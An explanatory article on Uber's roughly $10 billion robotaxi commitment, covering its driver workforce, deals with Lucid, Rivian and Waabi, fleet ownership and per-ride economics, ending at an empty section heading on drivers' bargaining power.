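# Uber's $10 billion robotaxi plan and the future of its drivers

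## How Uber worked before the plan, and who its drivers are

Uber Technologies is an American company whose app lets people order rides, meals and groceries. Founded in 2009 and based in San Francisco, it operates in about 70 countries and more than 15,000 cities. Its ride and delivery businesses are close to equal in size. Uber's *2025 Annual Report* puts the value of rides that year at about $97.5 billion and of deliveries at about $90.9 billion, with a much smaller business matching lorries to freight. In the third quarter of 2026 the company handled 4.1 billion trips and had 215 million monthly customers, according to secwatch.observer's results summary, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That is about 45 million trips a day, though Uber counts every delivery order as a trip.

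For most of its history Uber has owned almost none of the cars its customers ride in. It runs the app and matches riders with drivers, while other people own the cars and pay their costs. This is usually called an asset-light model. In 2025 Uber took in $52.0 billion of revenue and spent a total of $336 million on property and equipment. In April 2026 the Financial Times calculated that Uber had committed more than $10 billion to buying self-driving cars and stakes in the companies that make them. That is a large change of direction, even though the spending is spread over several years and some of it is conditional.

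### One trip, and who pays for what

A rider enters a destination and sees a price. Uber's software offers the trip to a nearby driver, who can accept or ignore it. If the driver accepts, the app guides the driver to the pickup point and then the destination, charges the rider at the end and credits the driver's account. Rider and driver never negotiate, because Uber's pricing models set both the fare and the driver's pay, and either can change without the other. In some markets where Uber was competing hard for drivers, a driver's pay for a trip, including bonuses, has at times matched or exceeded the fare.

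Fares also rise when ride requests in an area exceed the available cars. The higher prices put off some riders and attract more drivers. Some governments have objected to this "surge" pricing. In 2018, Honolulu became the first US city to pass a law capping it, and Uber has agreed to stay within official maximum fares in India's major cities.

Drivers supply the car, which means buying or renting it, fuelling or charging it, cleaning and repairing it, and absorbing the fall in its resale value as the miles add up. They also supply their time, including time spent waiting for requests. Utilisation is the share of a driver's (or a car's) available time that is spent on paid trips. A driver who is available for ten hours and spends six of them on paid trips has a utilisation of 60%, and usually earns nothing for the other four. Under the traditional model, an idle car costs Uber very little.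 When demand drops, many drivers log off but keep paying for their cars.

Insurance is the main exception to this division of costs. Uber requires drivers to carry their own car insurance in most countries, but in many cases it also buys cover for them, partly through its own insurance company. Its insurance costs are highest in the United States and Canada. In 2025, higher rates per mile and more miles added $851 million to the rides business's insurance expense.

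Uber's take rate is the share of what riders pay that the company records as revenue, before costs such as insurance. Uber calls this its revenue margin. In 2025, its rides business recorded $29.7 billion of revenue on $97.5 billion of rides, a take rate of about 30%.

The $97.5 billion includes taxes, tolls and fees and leaves out tips, so the other 70% is not what drivers received. The accounting also differs from country to country. Suppose a rider pays $20 and the driver gets $15. In most places Uber treats itself as an agent that arranged the ride and records $5 of revenue, a take rate of 25%. In some markets it is legally the provider of the ride, so it records the full $20 as revenue and the driver's $15 as a cost. That makes the take rate 100%, even though Uber and the driver earn the same amounts as before. The worldwide figure combines the two methods, so it can change because of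 bookkeeping or contracts as well as drivers' pay.

### Contractors who bring their own cars

Uber drivers carry passengers in cars they own or rent. Couriers deliver food or shopping, and can do so without a car that qualifies for passenger work. Uber treats most drivers and couriers as independent contractors, who sell a service as their own small business, rather than as employees. In most countries, contractors have weaker claims than employees to a minimum wage, overtime, paid breaks and social insurance, or no claim at all.

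Uber defends the classification on the grounds that drivers choose whether, when and where to work, and may work for competitors, as many do. Drivers also provide the vehicle, which supports Uber's legal position and saves it the cost of buying cars.

Courts and legislatures have not settled whether Uber's drivers are employees. More than 150,000 US drivers and couriers have filed arbitration claims arguing that Uber misclassified them, or have said they intend to, and Uber has settled with a majority of them. In California, Assembly Bill 5, which took effect in January 2020, could have made drivers employees, but that November voters approved Proposition 22, which sets terms for keeping them as contractors and adds an earnings floor, injury insurance and help with health costs. In December 2024, Mexico's Congress gave employee status to platform workers who earn more than one minimum salary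 a month. New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in November 2025 that four drivers were employees while logged in. France's highest court ruled for Uber in July 2025, after two earlier rulings for drivers. Uber expects it would raise fares significantly if it had to employ its drivers generally, and doubts it could hire most of the people who now work through the app.

### How many there are, and how much they work

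Uber had about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025. Its drivers and couriers outnumber them by nearly 300 to one. Angelo (2026), in *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, puts the number of contractors at more than 9.5 million worldwide. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, gave investors a better-defined count in *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), saying that 9.7 million drivers and couriers were using the platform each month, 19% more than a year earlier. Together they took home over $24 billion in the fourth quarter, or roughly $2,500 each.

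Both totals include couriers. Uber's annual report uses "Drivers" to mean both passenger drivers and couriers, so its statements about "Drivers" often cover people who have never carried a passenger. None of these figures covers only passenger drivers, who have the most to lose from self-driving taxis. Deliveries bring in nearly as much money as rides, so couriers could easily make up a large part of the 9.7 million. But the split cannot be worked out from the money, because a meal and a ride take different amounts of time and many people do both.

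Most of this workforce is part-time, judging only by hours on Uber. *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), Uber's white paper on how self-driving cars should be introduced, reports that 61% of drivers and couriers worldwide use Uber for fewer than 20 hours a week and 85% for fewer than 40. That leaves 24% who use it for between 20 and 40 hours and 15% who use it for 40 or more. In a workforce of 9.7 million, that 15% would be nearly 1.5 million people.

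These percentages count drivers, not hours worked. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers average 10 hours a week in the lowest band, 30 in the middle and 45 in the top. The full-timers, 15% of the workforce, would then supply about a third of the hours, and everyone working 20 hours or more would supply about 70%. A rider is much more likely to get a driver who depends on the work than the 61% figure suggests. The figures also cover only time on Uber. A driver who spends 25 hours a week on Uber and 20 on Lyft, its main American competitor, works full-time but appears in the middle band.

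The money still matters a good deal to many part-timers. Uber describes platform work as a way into the labour market and a safety net for groups including women, caregivers and people from lower-income communities. Working short hours is therefore weak evidence that a person could lose the work without hardship.

### Uber's own self-driving cars

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself within a set area. Some robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, while others carry a safety operator, who sits in the car to take over if the system fails. Unlike an Uber driver, a safety operator watches the car drive itself and is normally supplied by the company testing or running it.

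Uber first tried to build self-driving cars itself. In 2015, when its ride business was about six years old, it recruited robotics experts and set up the unit that became its Advanced Technologies Group. Uber wanted a proprietary system that would replace human drivers and cut costs, according to an April 2026 history of the programme by S&P Global Mobility, an automotive research business.

On the night of 18 March 2018 one of the unit's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's self-driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds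 before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Uber's software would not brake hard to soften a crash, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down at a mobile phone until about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

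The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. They also blamed the unit's "inadequate safety culture", including poor supervision of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

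The programme continued for more than two years after the crash. In 2019 the investor SoftBank and the Japanese companies Toyota and Denso put $1 billion into the unit, then valued at $7.25 billion. But the unit was losing a lot of money, and in 2020 Uber was cutting expensive projects to reach a profit in 2021, as Fortune (2020) reported. On 7 December 2020 Aurora (2020), a self-driving start-up founded three years earlier, announced that it was buying the unit.

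Unusually for a seller, Uber put money into the deal. It handed over its self-driving unit, invested $400 million in Aurora and received 26% of the company. Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board. The deal also guaranteed that Aurora's self-driving vehicles would launch on Uber's network, so Uber could offer rides in them without building the technology itself. But Aurora planned to start with lorries, so Uber had to look elsewhere for cars that could carry passengers soon.

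Uber offers robotaxis through partnerships in which the developer brings the self-driving system and Uber brings the riders. This leaves most of the cost and risk of development with the partner. S&P Global Mobility found that by April 2026, customers could use the Uber app to get a Waymo car in Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, an Avride car in Dallas, and a car from Motional, a subsidiary of the carmaker Hyundai, in Las Vegas. The Chinese developer WeRide supplied the service in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh. Uber often says it has more than 25 partners. That total makes its robotaxi business look somewhat larger than it is, since S&P Global Mobility's list of agreements also includes self-driving lorries and small delivery robots that travel on pavements.

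### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, grew out of a Google project begun in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In June 2026 it had 3,871 robotaxis in ten US metropolitan areas and was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week. In most of its cities, riders book through Waymo's own app, which doesn't offer human drivers. In Austin and Atlanta, they book through Uber. Waymo is therefore one of Uber's most important suppliers, but also the company best able to operate without it. Tesla is developing a robotaxi service around its own vehicles. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and is working on a service in the San Francisco area. Uber lists all three in its annual report as current or potential competitors.

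Robotaxis compete with Uber's drivers more directly than Lyft does, because a passenger who switches from Uber to Waymo's app no longer needs a human driver, while one who switches to Lyft still does, very possibly the same one. Waymo is still small by comparison, with 500,000 rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, against Uber's 45 million daily trips and deliveries. In February 2026 Khosrowshahi said robotaxis, on Uber's app and off it, made up 0.1% of ride-hailing trips worldwide.

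## What the $10 billion consists of

The Financial Times, not Uber, first put the figure at more than $10 billion. On 15 April 2026, it added up Uber's robotaxi deals using analysts' estimates and information from people familiar with the terms. Mishra's Reuters report from the same day, *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift, FT says*, gave the two parts of the total. Uber was on track to spend more than $7.5 billion on robotaxi fleets over the next few years and more than $2.5 billion on equity stakes in its partner companies.

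All of this depends on the partners reaching deployment milestones. A partner that falls far enough behind might never receive some of the money.

Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and Uber did not immediately respond to questions about it. Smart Cities Dive, an American trade publication, was less cautious. It credited the Financial Times but opened its summary by saying that Uber "will invest more than $10 billion in robotaxis". That wording could lead readers to mistake the newspaper's estimate of conditional spending for a settled company budget.

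### What Uber has confirmed

Almost four months later, Uber published its own figure. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), dated 5 August, Khosrowshahi told investors that the company expected to commit over $10 billion "over the coming years" to equity investments, infrastructure and vehicle offtake commitments. An offtake commitment is a promise to buy an agreed amount of what a manufacturer produces. Carmakers want these commitments because a guaranteed customer reduces the risk of spending heavily to put a new model into production.

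Uber's total matches the Financial Times's, but it may cover different things. The newspaper divided the money into $7.5 billion for cars and $2.5 billion for shares. Uber listed three categories, including infrastructure, which the newspaper did not, and gave no amount for any of them. Uber also said it expected to commit the money, while the newspaper reported that the money was already committed. Uber has therefore confirmed the plan's rough size, but not the newspaper's split.

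Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's chief financial officer, said on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that some of the money buys shares in companies developing self-driving software. These investments are usually tied to milestones, and Uber hopes they will give it priority when a partner's technology is ready for paying passengers. The rest helps get services started by supporting fleet operations, paying for property or making commitments to carmakers. Krishnamurthy said that Uber had already announced most of the investments over the previous year or so. The August figure is therefore largely the same money that the Financial Times counted in April.

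Most of the effect on Uber's accounts is still to come. Krishnamurthy told investors that Uber would estimate the effect on profits as large-scale deployment approached. Uber's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, was $10.1 billion in the year to June 2026, so the robotaxi plan would use about one year's free cash flow, spread over several years.

Khosrowshahi also said in August that Uber's partners had committed approximately 120,000 vehicles to its network over the coming years. TechSpot, a technology news site, combined this figure with the $10 billion and reported that Uber planned to spend about that amount to deploy 120,000 robotaxis. Uber had not said this. It had said that its partners were committing the vehicles to its network, without specifying who would pay for them.

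The two numbers do overlap. Krishnamurthy said that "a lot of" the 120,000 cars would be examples of Uber using its balance sheet to help partners. But that isn't all of them, and Uber might help in ways that cost much less than the full price of a car, such as leasing a depot or guaranteeing part of a loan. Almost all of the fleet is also still to come. Uber expected to have about 700 fully autonomous cars on its app by the end of 2026, well under 1% of 120,000, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026).

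### The Lucid, Rivian and Waabi deals

News reports often use "commit", "order", "buy" and "own" as if they meant the same thing. A commitment is a promise to buy or invest, often with conditions. An order asks a manufacturer for a definite number of cars on agreed terms. A purchase happens when the buyer pays for the car and receives it. The owner holds the car after that and loses money as it wears out.

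The same company does not have to do all four. Uber could commit to 1,000 cars, order them, buy them on delivery and sell them the next day to an investment fund. The fund could then lease them to a fleet partner, a company that charges, cleans and repairs robotaxis that operate through Uber. Uber would then own none of the cars, though all of them would carry its passengers.

**Lucid and Nuro.** Uber's firmest promise is to Lucid, an American maker of luxury electric cars. In the summer of 2025, Uber agreed with Lucid and Nuro to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid Gravity SUVs over six years. Nuro, a Californian start-up, would supply the self-driving technology. Uber also said it would invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the two companies (Gil, 2026, *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*).

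On 14 April 2026, the day before the Financial Times published its sum, Lucid (2026) announced that the total had risen to at least 35,000 cars, including the Gravity and a planned midsize model. Uber promised Lucid another $200 million, bringing its total investment in the carmaker to $500 million. Argaam's *Lucid to receive new investments from PIF’s unit, Uber; plans share offering* (2026) describes the 35,000 as a "purchase commitment" by Uber for cars designed exclusively for its robotaxi service.

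By the end of that month, Uber had already put some of its Lucid investment into shares of the company rather than its cars. Stocktwits' *LCID Stock Pops After Hours As Uber Loads Up On More Shares* reported that Uber owned nearly 37.8 million shares, or 11.5% of Lucid.

On Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi described the deal as a big order with "guaranteed volume" and said the car could cost $70,000 to $80,000. At those prices, 35,000 cars would cost $2.45 billion to $2.8 billion.

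The volume is guaranteed only if Lucid can build the cars. An analyst on the same call asked whether it could, given recent press reports about the company. Khosrowshahi answered that Lucid's new chief executive, Silvio Napoli, was taking difficult but necessary steps to cut costs, and that Lucid had the support of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. An affiliate of the fund had agreed in April to invest another $550 million in Lucid. WardsAuto, a trade publication, put Lucid's total new funding at $1.05 billion, including $200 million from Uber and $300 million from a sale of shares.

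Khosrowshahi had good reason to sound confident. Uber is a large shareholder in Lucid, and the Saudi fund is a large shareholder in Uber and has a representative on Uber's board. These ties make Lucid less likely to run out of money before it delivers. But if Lucid does fail, Uber stands to lose both money on its shares and its supply of cars.

**Rivian.** Uber announced its agreement with Rivian, a Californian maker of electric pickups, SUVs and delivery vans, on 19 March 2026. News reports gave it as $1.25 billion and 50,000 robotaxis, but both numbers are upper limits. *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the companies expect "Uber, or its fleet partners" to buy 10,000 self-driving versions of the Rivian R2, a smaller SUV that Rivian had not yet begun to make. The other 40,000 are an option for 2030, which Uber and its fleet partners are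 not obliged to use.

Uber promised Rivian an initial $300 million after signing, subject to regulatory approval. The remaining $950 million, payable in stages up to 2031, depends on Rivian reaching self-driving milestones by specific dates. Rivian designs the car, its computer and its driving software itself, so a delay in any of them could hold up the payments.

This $1.25 billion investment goes into Rivian as a company, and Uber or its fleet partners would still have to buy each robotaxi. Dividing the investment by 50,000 vehicles gives $25,000 a car, but that is not the purchase price.

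**Waabi.** The deal with Waabi, a Canadian company that started out developing self-driving lorries, is the least definite of the three. In February 2026 Khosrowshahi told investors that Waabi had just announced a move into robotaxis, "with a goal to put 25,000 robotaxis exclusively on Uber". He did not say who would buy or own the cars, what they would cost or when they would be delivered. The goal also binds Uber much less than its commitment to buy cars from Lucid.

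Uber's deals with Lucid and Rivian account for a good part of the equity in the Financial Times's total. Lucid's $500 million and the full $1.25 billion for Rivian add up to $1.75 billion. If the newspaper counted both in full, at least $750 million was left for Nuro and other partners. Of the $1.75 billion, however, $950 million depended on Rivian meeting later milestones, and another $300 million was awaiting regulatory approval.

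Uber argues that its stakes also attract other investors. Krishnamurthy said in August that for every dollar Uber had invested in its self-driving software partners, those partners had raised another $2.50 elsewhere. Uber's support may well have reassured some of those investors, but the ratio doesn't show how many would have invested anyway.

### Counting the cars and their price

The three deals total 70,000 cars, or 110,000 with the Rivian option. Some of these cars are promised much more firmly than others.

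| Deal | Cars | What stands behind the number | Named buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid and Nuro | At least 35,000 | Purchase commitment | Uber |
| Rivian, first batch | 10,000 | Expected purchase | Uber or its fleet partners |
| Rivian, option | Up to 40,000 | Right to buy in 2030 | Uber or its fleet partners |
| Waabi | 25,000 | Goal | None |

Uber's own figure of 120,000 is higher than either total because it also covers other partners, including the carmaker Stellantis. On Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi mentioned an initial 5,000 Stellantis vehicles that would run on technology from the chipmaker Nvidia. These bring the count to 75,000 without the Rivian option, or 115,000 with it.

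The second total is very close to 120,000, and the simplest explanation is that Uber counted all 50,000 Rivians. In that case, a third of the 120,000 would be cars that nobody has yet agreed to buy. But Khosrowshahi did not list the deals behind Uber's figure, so it may instead leave out the option and include some 45,000 cars from other partners.

Dividing the Financial Times's $7.5 billion by 120,000 vehicles gives a rough price of $62,500 each. This is a little below the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid, but it is a plausible average if the other models are cheaper. On the August call, he described Rivian's parts and materials as very affordable.

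But this calculation takes a newspaper's cost estimate from April and divides it by a company's vehicle count from August. Nobody has said that the $7.5 billion would buy those 120,000 cars, and the answer changes sharply with the number of cars:

- Over the 110,000 cars in the three deals, including the Rivian option, it comes to about $68,000 each.
- Over the 70,000 without the option, it comes to about $107,000.
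- Over the 45,000 that Uber or its fleet partners have committed or expect to buy from Lucid and Rivian, it comes to about $167,000.

The last result is more than twice the Lucid price. At $75,000 each, those 45,000 cars would cost about $3.4 billion, less than half of the newspaper's $7.5 billion estimate for fleets, which would buy 100,000 cars at that price. The estimate therefore probably includes many cars that Uber has not firmly promised to buy, substantial other costs, or both. If Uber bought only the cars it has most clearly committed to, its spending on them could fall well short of the headline figure.

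However, $62,500 leaves out much of what it costs to put a robotaxi to work. The fleet needs depots, chargers, cleaners, mechanics, insurance and staff who can help a stuck car remotely. Someone has to pay interest on the money borrowed to buy the cars, and replace them when they wear out. The company that developed the driving system will also want to be paid for its use. Khosrowshahi did not specify whether the Lucid price included Nuro's sensors and computers.

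### Who will own the cars

Uber will probably own some robotaxis, at least for a time. The deals do not support the claim that it will own the whole fleet, and Uber has told investors that it hopes others will eventually own most of the cars.

When an analyst asked Khosrowshahi about this in November 2025, he replied that Uber could use its own balance sheet early on to find out whether the fleets make money. Later, he said, private equity firms or publicly traded funds would own the cars, much as real estate investment trusts own hotels. These trusts pass most of the income from their buildings to shareholders, and a hotel may carry a famous brand that does not own the building. Uber would like to play the brand's role, filling the cars with passengers while investors own them and collect a return.

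In August 2026, Uber was still evaluating ways to bring in external investors, according to Khosrowshahi. Krishnamurthy said it was working with "third-party financial sponsors" on possible structures. Neither named an investor that had agreed to take over cars from Uber.

The deals differ on who would own the cars. Uber is most likely to own the Lucids, since it has committed to buying them and no outside investor has yet come forward, though it could sell them later. A fleet partner could buy the 10,000 Rivian R2s from the start, so Uber could help put them on the road without ever owning one. Waabi's 25,000 cars have no named owner.

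Uber does not have to buy many of the robotaxis it already offers, because companies such as Waymo and Zoox supply their own. But it may not always be able to rely on this arrangement. Gil reported that Waymo had confirmed in November 2026 its plan to offer rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. Szumski (2026) argued in *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, that Waymo was increasingly entering new American cities alone, which made it more likely that Uber would have to finance robotaxis itself and hold them on its balance sheet.

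Selling the cars to investors might not remove all of that burden either. A fund that buys 10,000 robotaxis will want to know that passengers will fill them, and may ask Uber to guarantee a minimum income per car. If Uber agreed, it would have to make up the difference whenever low demand left income below that minimum, even though someone else owned the cars.

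## What changes when Uber pays for the cars

Under the asset-light model, Uber neither buys cars nor loses money when they stand empty. If it leased robotaxis for a fixed monthly sum, it would still avoid buying them but would pay for them even when they were empty.

### Who pays for an empty car

The table shows who normally bears each cost. Contracts can shift some of them, especially where a fleet partner is involved.

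| Cost | Human driver's car | Robotaxi owned by Uber | Robotaxi owned by a fleet partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Driver, or the firm the driver rents from | Uber | Fleet partner and its lenders |
| Depreciation | Driver or rental firm | Uber | Fleet partner |
| Fuel or charging | Driver | Uber | Fleet partner |
| Idle time | Driver, through unpaid waiting | Uber | Fleet partner |
| Falling demand | Mostly the driver; Uber loses its share of fares | Uber | Fleet partner, unless Uber guarantees its income |

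A car loses value as it ages and covers more miles. When a driver owns the car, this depreciation doesn't appear in Uber's accounts. If Uber bought all 35,000 Lucids at $75,000 each, the middle of Khosrowshahi's price range, and spread the cost evenly over five years, it would record about $525 million of depreciation a year. That is more than the $336 million it spent on all property and equipment in 2025.

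Uber can add human drivers cheaply because each one brings a car. A robotaxi fleet needs a large investment before it can grow, as S&P Global Mobility points out, and then brings new operating costs. Uber has earmarked more than $100 million for charging hubs alone.

Owning the cars also makes it harder for Uber to shrink when demand falls. Uber loses only its share of each missing fare with human drivers, but it would lose the whole fare with its own robotaxis. It could leave cars in the depot and save on electricity and cleaning, but they would keep ageing, and Uber would still owe rent on the depot and interest on any loans.

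Uber may carry some of this risk before it receives a car. Longport's *UBER (Trans): $10bn AV bet; buybacks yield to M&A for now*, a summary of the August 2026 earnings call, describes Uber's commitments to carmakers as "take-or-pay", which would mean Uber has to pay for the agreed number of cars even if it no longer wants them. This is weak evidence, because the official transcript marks the word before "commitments" as indiscernible.

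A fleet partner that owns the cars takes on most of these losses and will expect a return for doing so. On Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi said Uber already worked with the world's largest group of fleet operators and expected this to keep running costs down. Uber also wants to earn money from robotaxis it does not own. In February 2026 it launched Uber Autonomous Solutions, which offers robotaxi companies fleet operations, mapping, financing and other help, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Debuts New Services for Autonomous Vehicle Partners*.

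### A $20 ride with and without a driver

A rough calculation shows how busy a robotaxi must be before it earns Uber as much per ride as a human driver does. Uber has not told investors what a robotaxi costs to run, so the calculation leaves that figure open. It assumes that:

- The rider pays $20 for either ride, with no taxes, tolls or tip.
- Uber keeps 30% of the human-driven fare, or $6, and the driver gets $14.
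- Uber's $6 covers the same costs on both rides, including insurance.
- Uber owns the robotaxi, which costs $75,000, works every day for five years and is then worth nothing.

Five years is 1,825 days, so the car loses about $41 of value a day. A $57,000 car would lose about $31.

With no driver to pay, each robotaxi trip leaves $14 for the costs of the car. Three trips a day would cover the depreciation, but the car has other costs too, from electricity to loan interest. The number of trips needed each day is the depreciation plus these other daily costs, divided by $14. The amounts in the left-hand column below are illustrations, not estimates.

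| Other costs per day | Trips needed, $75,000 car | Trips needed, $57,000 car |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| $100 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| $200 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| $300 | 24.4 | 23.7 |

The price of the car matters much less than the cost of running it. Cutting $18,000 from the price lowers the number of daily trips needed to cover costs by less than one, while cutting $100 from the daily running costs lowers it by about seven.

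Removing the driver saves Uber less than the full $14, because the driver was using part of that money to pay for a car. A robotaxi's owner has to cover the car's costs instead, usually for a more expensive vehicle.

Khosrowshahi told investors in August that daily trips per robotaxi on Uber were often in the mid-20s to low 30s. At 25 trips, the car in this example would have $350 a day to cover its costs. After depreciation, $309 would remain, or about $113,000 a year. If running costs were below that, the robotaxi would earn Uber more than the human-driven rides. A safety operator would probably eliminate that advantage, because staffing the car for 16 hours a day at an assumed $20 an hour would cost $320.

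The result also depends heavily on the city. Khosrowshahi estimated in February that robotaxi fares in Los Angeles were about 20% below those of UberX, Uber's standard service. Robotaxis there made fewer than half as many daily trips as those on Uber in Austin and Atlanta. With a $16 fare and 12 trips a day, the car in the example would have about $93 a day left after depreciation, instead of $309. In San Francisco, robotaxi rides generally cost at least 15% more than UberX. These are Uber's estimates of its competitors' business, and Uber has an interest in showing that robotaxis do better on its app.

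Uber's own trip counts come from small fleets in places with many riders. Khosrowshahi said the counts had stayed stable as the Austin and Atlanta fleets grew, but those fleets still numbered only in the hundreds. Tens of thousands of cars would be harder to fill. S&P Global Mobility expects that Uber could run its robotaxis nearly around the clock, whereas human drivers may log off when business is slow. It adds that robotaxis will still drive empty between passengers, and that few people want rides at some hours.

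Khosrowshahi said that demand in Austin on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and that demand at the quietest times of day falls to about 5% of the weekly peak. Suppose a $75,000 robotaxi has $200 of other daily costs. If it makes 25 trips on Saturday, it earns a profit of $109 that day. If its Monday trips fall in line with demand, to an average of 11.25, it loses about $84. Human drivers face the same drop in demand, but Uber does not cover their losses.

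Uber pays a driver for each trip, while most of a robotaxi's costs continue even when it sits idle. That gives the car's owner a strong reason to keep it busy. Suppose a rider pays $20 for a trip. If a driver takes it, Uber pays the driver $14 and keeps $6. If Uber sends its own idle robotaxi, the trip adds $4 of electricity, cleaning and wear, so Uber is $16 better off. Uber would therefore gain $10 by using its own car, although a nearby driver's faster pickup might sometimes be worth more than that. If a fleet partner owned the robotaxi and received the same $14 as a driver, Uber would keep $6 either way.

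### How much of the fare Uber keeps

The 30% in this example is about what Uber took from rides in 2025, up from about 23% in 2020. On a $20 fare, that is an increase from $4.60 to $6. Uber says that in the United States it keeps less than 20%, or under $4 of a $20 fare, after paying for insurance and incentives. The driver does not receive all of the rest, because some of it goes to insurers.

Roughly four points of the seven-point rise in Uber's worldwide take rate on rides since 2020 came from a change in its British accounting. In 2022 Uber began recording full fares there as revenue. In January 2026, after a British tax ruling, it went back to recording only its own share of fares outside London. Uber told investors that this reversal alone cut the worldwide take rate by about four percentage points in the second quarter, without affecting its profits.

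In all, the take rate on rides fell by nearly five points in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Krishnamurthy attributed most of the remaining point to spending on cheaper services, such as motorcycle rides in Brazil. The take rate also fell across the whole company, including deliveries. In the third quarter the value of customers' bookings rose 20% while revenue rose 10%, to $14.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Revenue was about 25% of bookings. Neither the long rise in the take rate nor its recent fall reliably shows what drivers earn.

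Robotaxis would make the take rate even harder to interpret. If Uber owned the car, it would probably record the whole $20 as revenue, because no driver would be selling the ride. Its take rate would then be 100%, even if the car lost money. Profit after the car's costs would be a better measure, and Khosrowshahi expects it to start low. In February he told analysts that Uber usually launches new products at lower margins than its established ones, and that its current robotaxi deals would make money "at scale" at today's fares.

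### Is Uber abandoning the asset-light model?

Uber's executives present the car purchases as temporary. In prepared remarks to investors in February 2026, Khosrowshahi and Krishnamurthy said that the company intended "to remain asset-light" in the long term but might buy some vehicles in the first years to reach the market faster. Khosrowshahi told analysts the same day that Uber was putting up its own capital "to guarantee supply".

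Khosrowshahi has predicted for some time that outside investors would take over paying for the cars. In August 2025 he said there would be "plenty of financing" once Uber had shown how much a robotaxi could earn in a day (Kumaresan, 2025, *Uber CEO Hints At More Robotaxi Partnerships And Strong Investor Demand*). Six months later he said that banks and other institutions were already lending to some of Uber's fleet partners, which usually bought ordinary electric cars, and that these purchases would shift to robotaxis. He repeated his comparison with hotels, this time naming Marriott.

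Earlier in 2026, Uber set up a $1 billion financing arrangement with the Spanish bank Santander for its traditional fleet partners, and it regards the deal as a template for robotaxis. By November it was working on similar arrangements for vehicles and infrastructure.

Uber can wait a little longer before it raises outside money. It expects to have about 2,000 driverless cars on its network by the end of 2027, and buying all of them at $75,000 each would cost $150 million. The 35,000 Lucids would cost more than 17 times as much, so the need for outside money will become pressing only when carmakers start delivering in volume.

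Robotaxis may be harder to finance than the cars in the Santander deal. If a borrower defaults on a loan for ordinary electric cars, the bank can sell the cars to almost anyone. A robotaxi is worth its full price only to an operator with a permit and continuing support from the developer of its driving system. The hotel comparison is weak on this point, since a hotel owner can switch from Marriott to another brand. Lenders may therefore ask for a higher return or an income guarantee from Uber.

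Some investors worry about how much capital the plan will require. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked Khosrowshahi in February how capital-intensive he wanted the robotaxi business to be. Szumski considers asset-light partnerships the best way for Uber to take part in the robotaxi business. He also warns that driver shortages abroad, caused partly by high fuel prices, might force Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it would like and earn less on each ride.

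Buying cars also leaves Uber less money for other uses. In February, Krishnamurthy said that Uber could invest in robotaxis, make selected acquisitions and buy back its shares without choosing between them. In the second quarter, Uber spent about $4 billion building a stake in the delivery company Delivery Hero and bought back $510 million of its shares, down from $1.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That drop, which robotaxis did not cause, shows that large purchases do force Uber to make choices.

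Other investors fear that robotaxi companies will bypass Uber. Brian Nowak of the bank Morgan Stanley raised a similar concern with Khosrowshahi in February, saying that technologies needing heavy investment often end up with one company holding most of the market. A dominant robotaxi company could fill its cars through its own app and would have little need for Uber's. Khosrowshahi answered that several developers already had working systems and that Nvidia was building technology that would become an industry standard. He predicted that in ten years every new car sold would come with advanced self-driving software, leaving Uber with many suppliers to choose from.

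The evidence so far is mixed. Waymo is moving towards its own app even in Austin and Atlanta, but Singh (2026) reported in November, in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, that Amazon's Zoox had put its cars on Uber for the first time. This matters because Amazon could afford to build a ride service without Uber. But a developer can join Uber without depending on it, and Uber itself expects some developers to run their own apps and use Uber's to find extra passengers.

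Uber's fear of being bypassed is another reason for it to buy cars. Waymo can take its cars elsewhere when its contracts allow, while a car that Uber owns stays under Uber's control as long as the developer keeps supporting its driving system. Uber will probably have to own more cars if more companies follow Waymo, and can own fewer if they follow Zoox. For the cars it has promised to buy, Uber has given up its asset-light model for now, and it can return to that model only if someone else agrees to bear the losses when those cars are empty. It still uses the model elsewhere, since other companies supply many of the robotaxis on its app and human drivers still provide almost all of its rides.

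### What each outcome would mean for drivers' bargaining power

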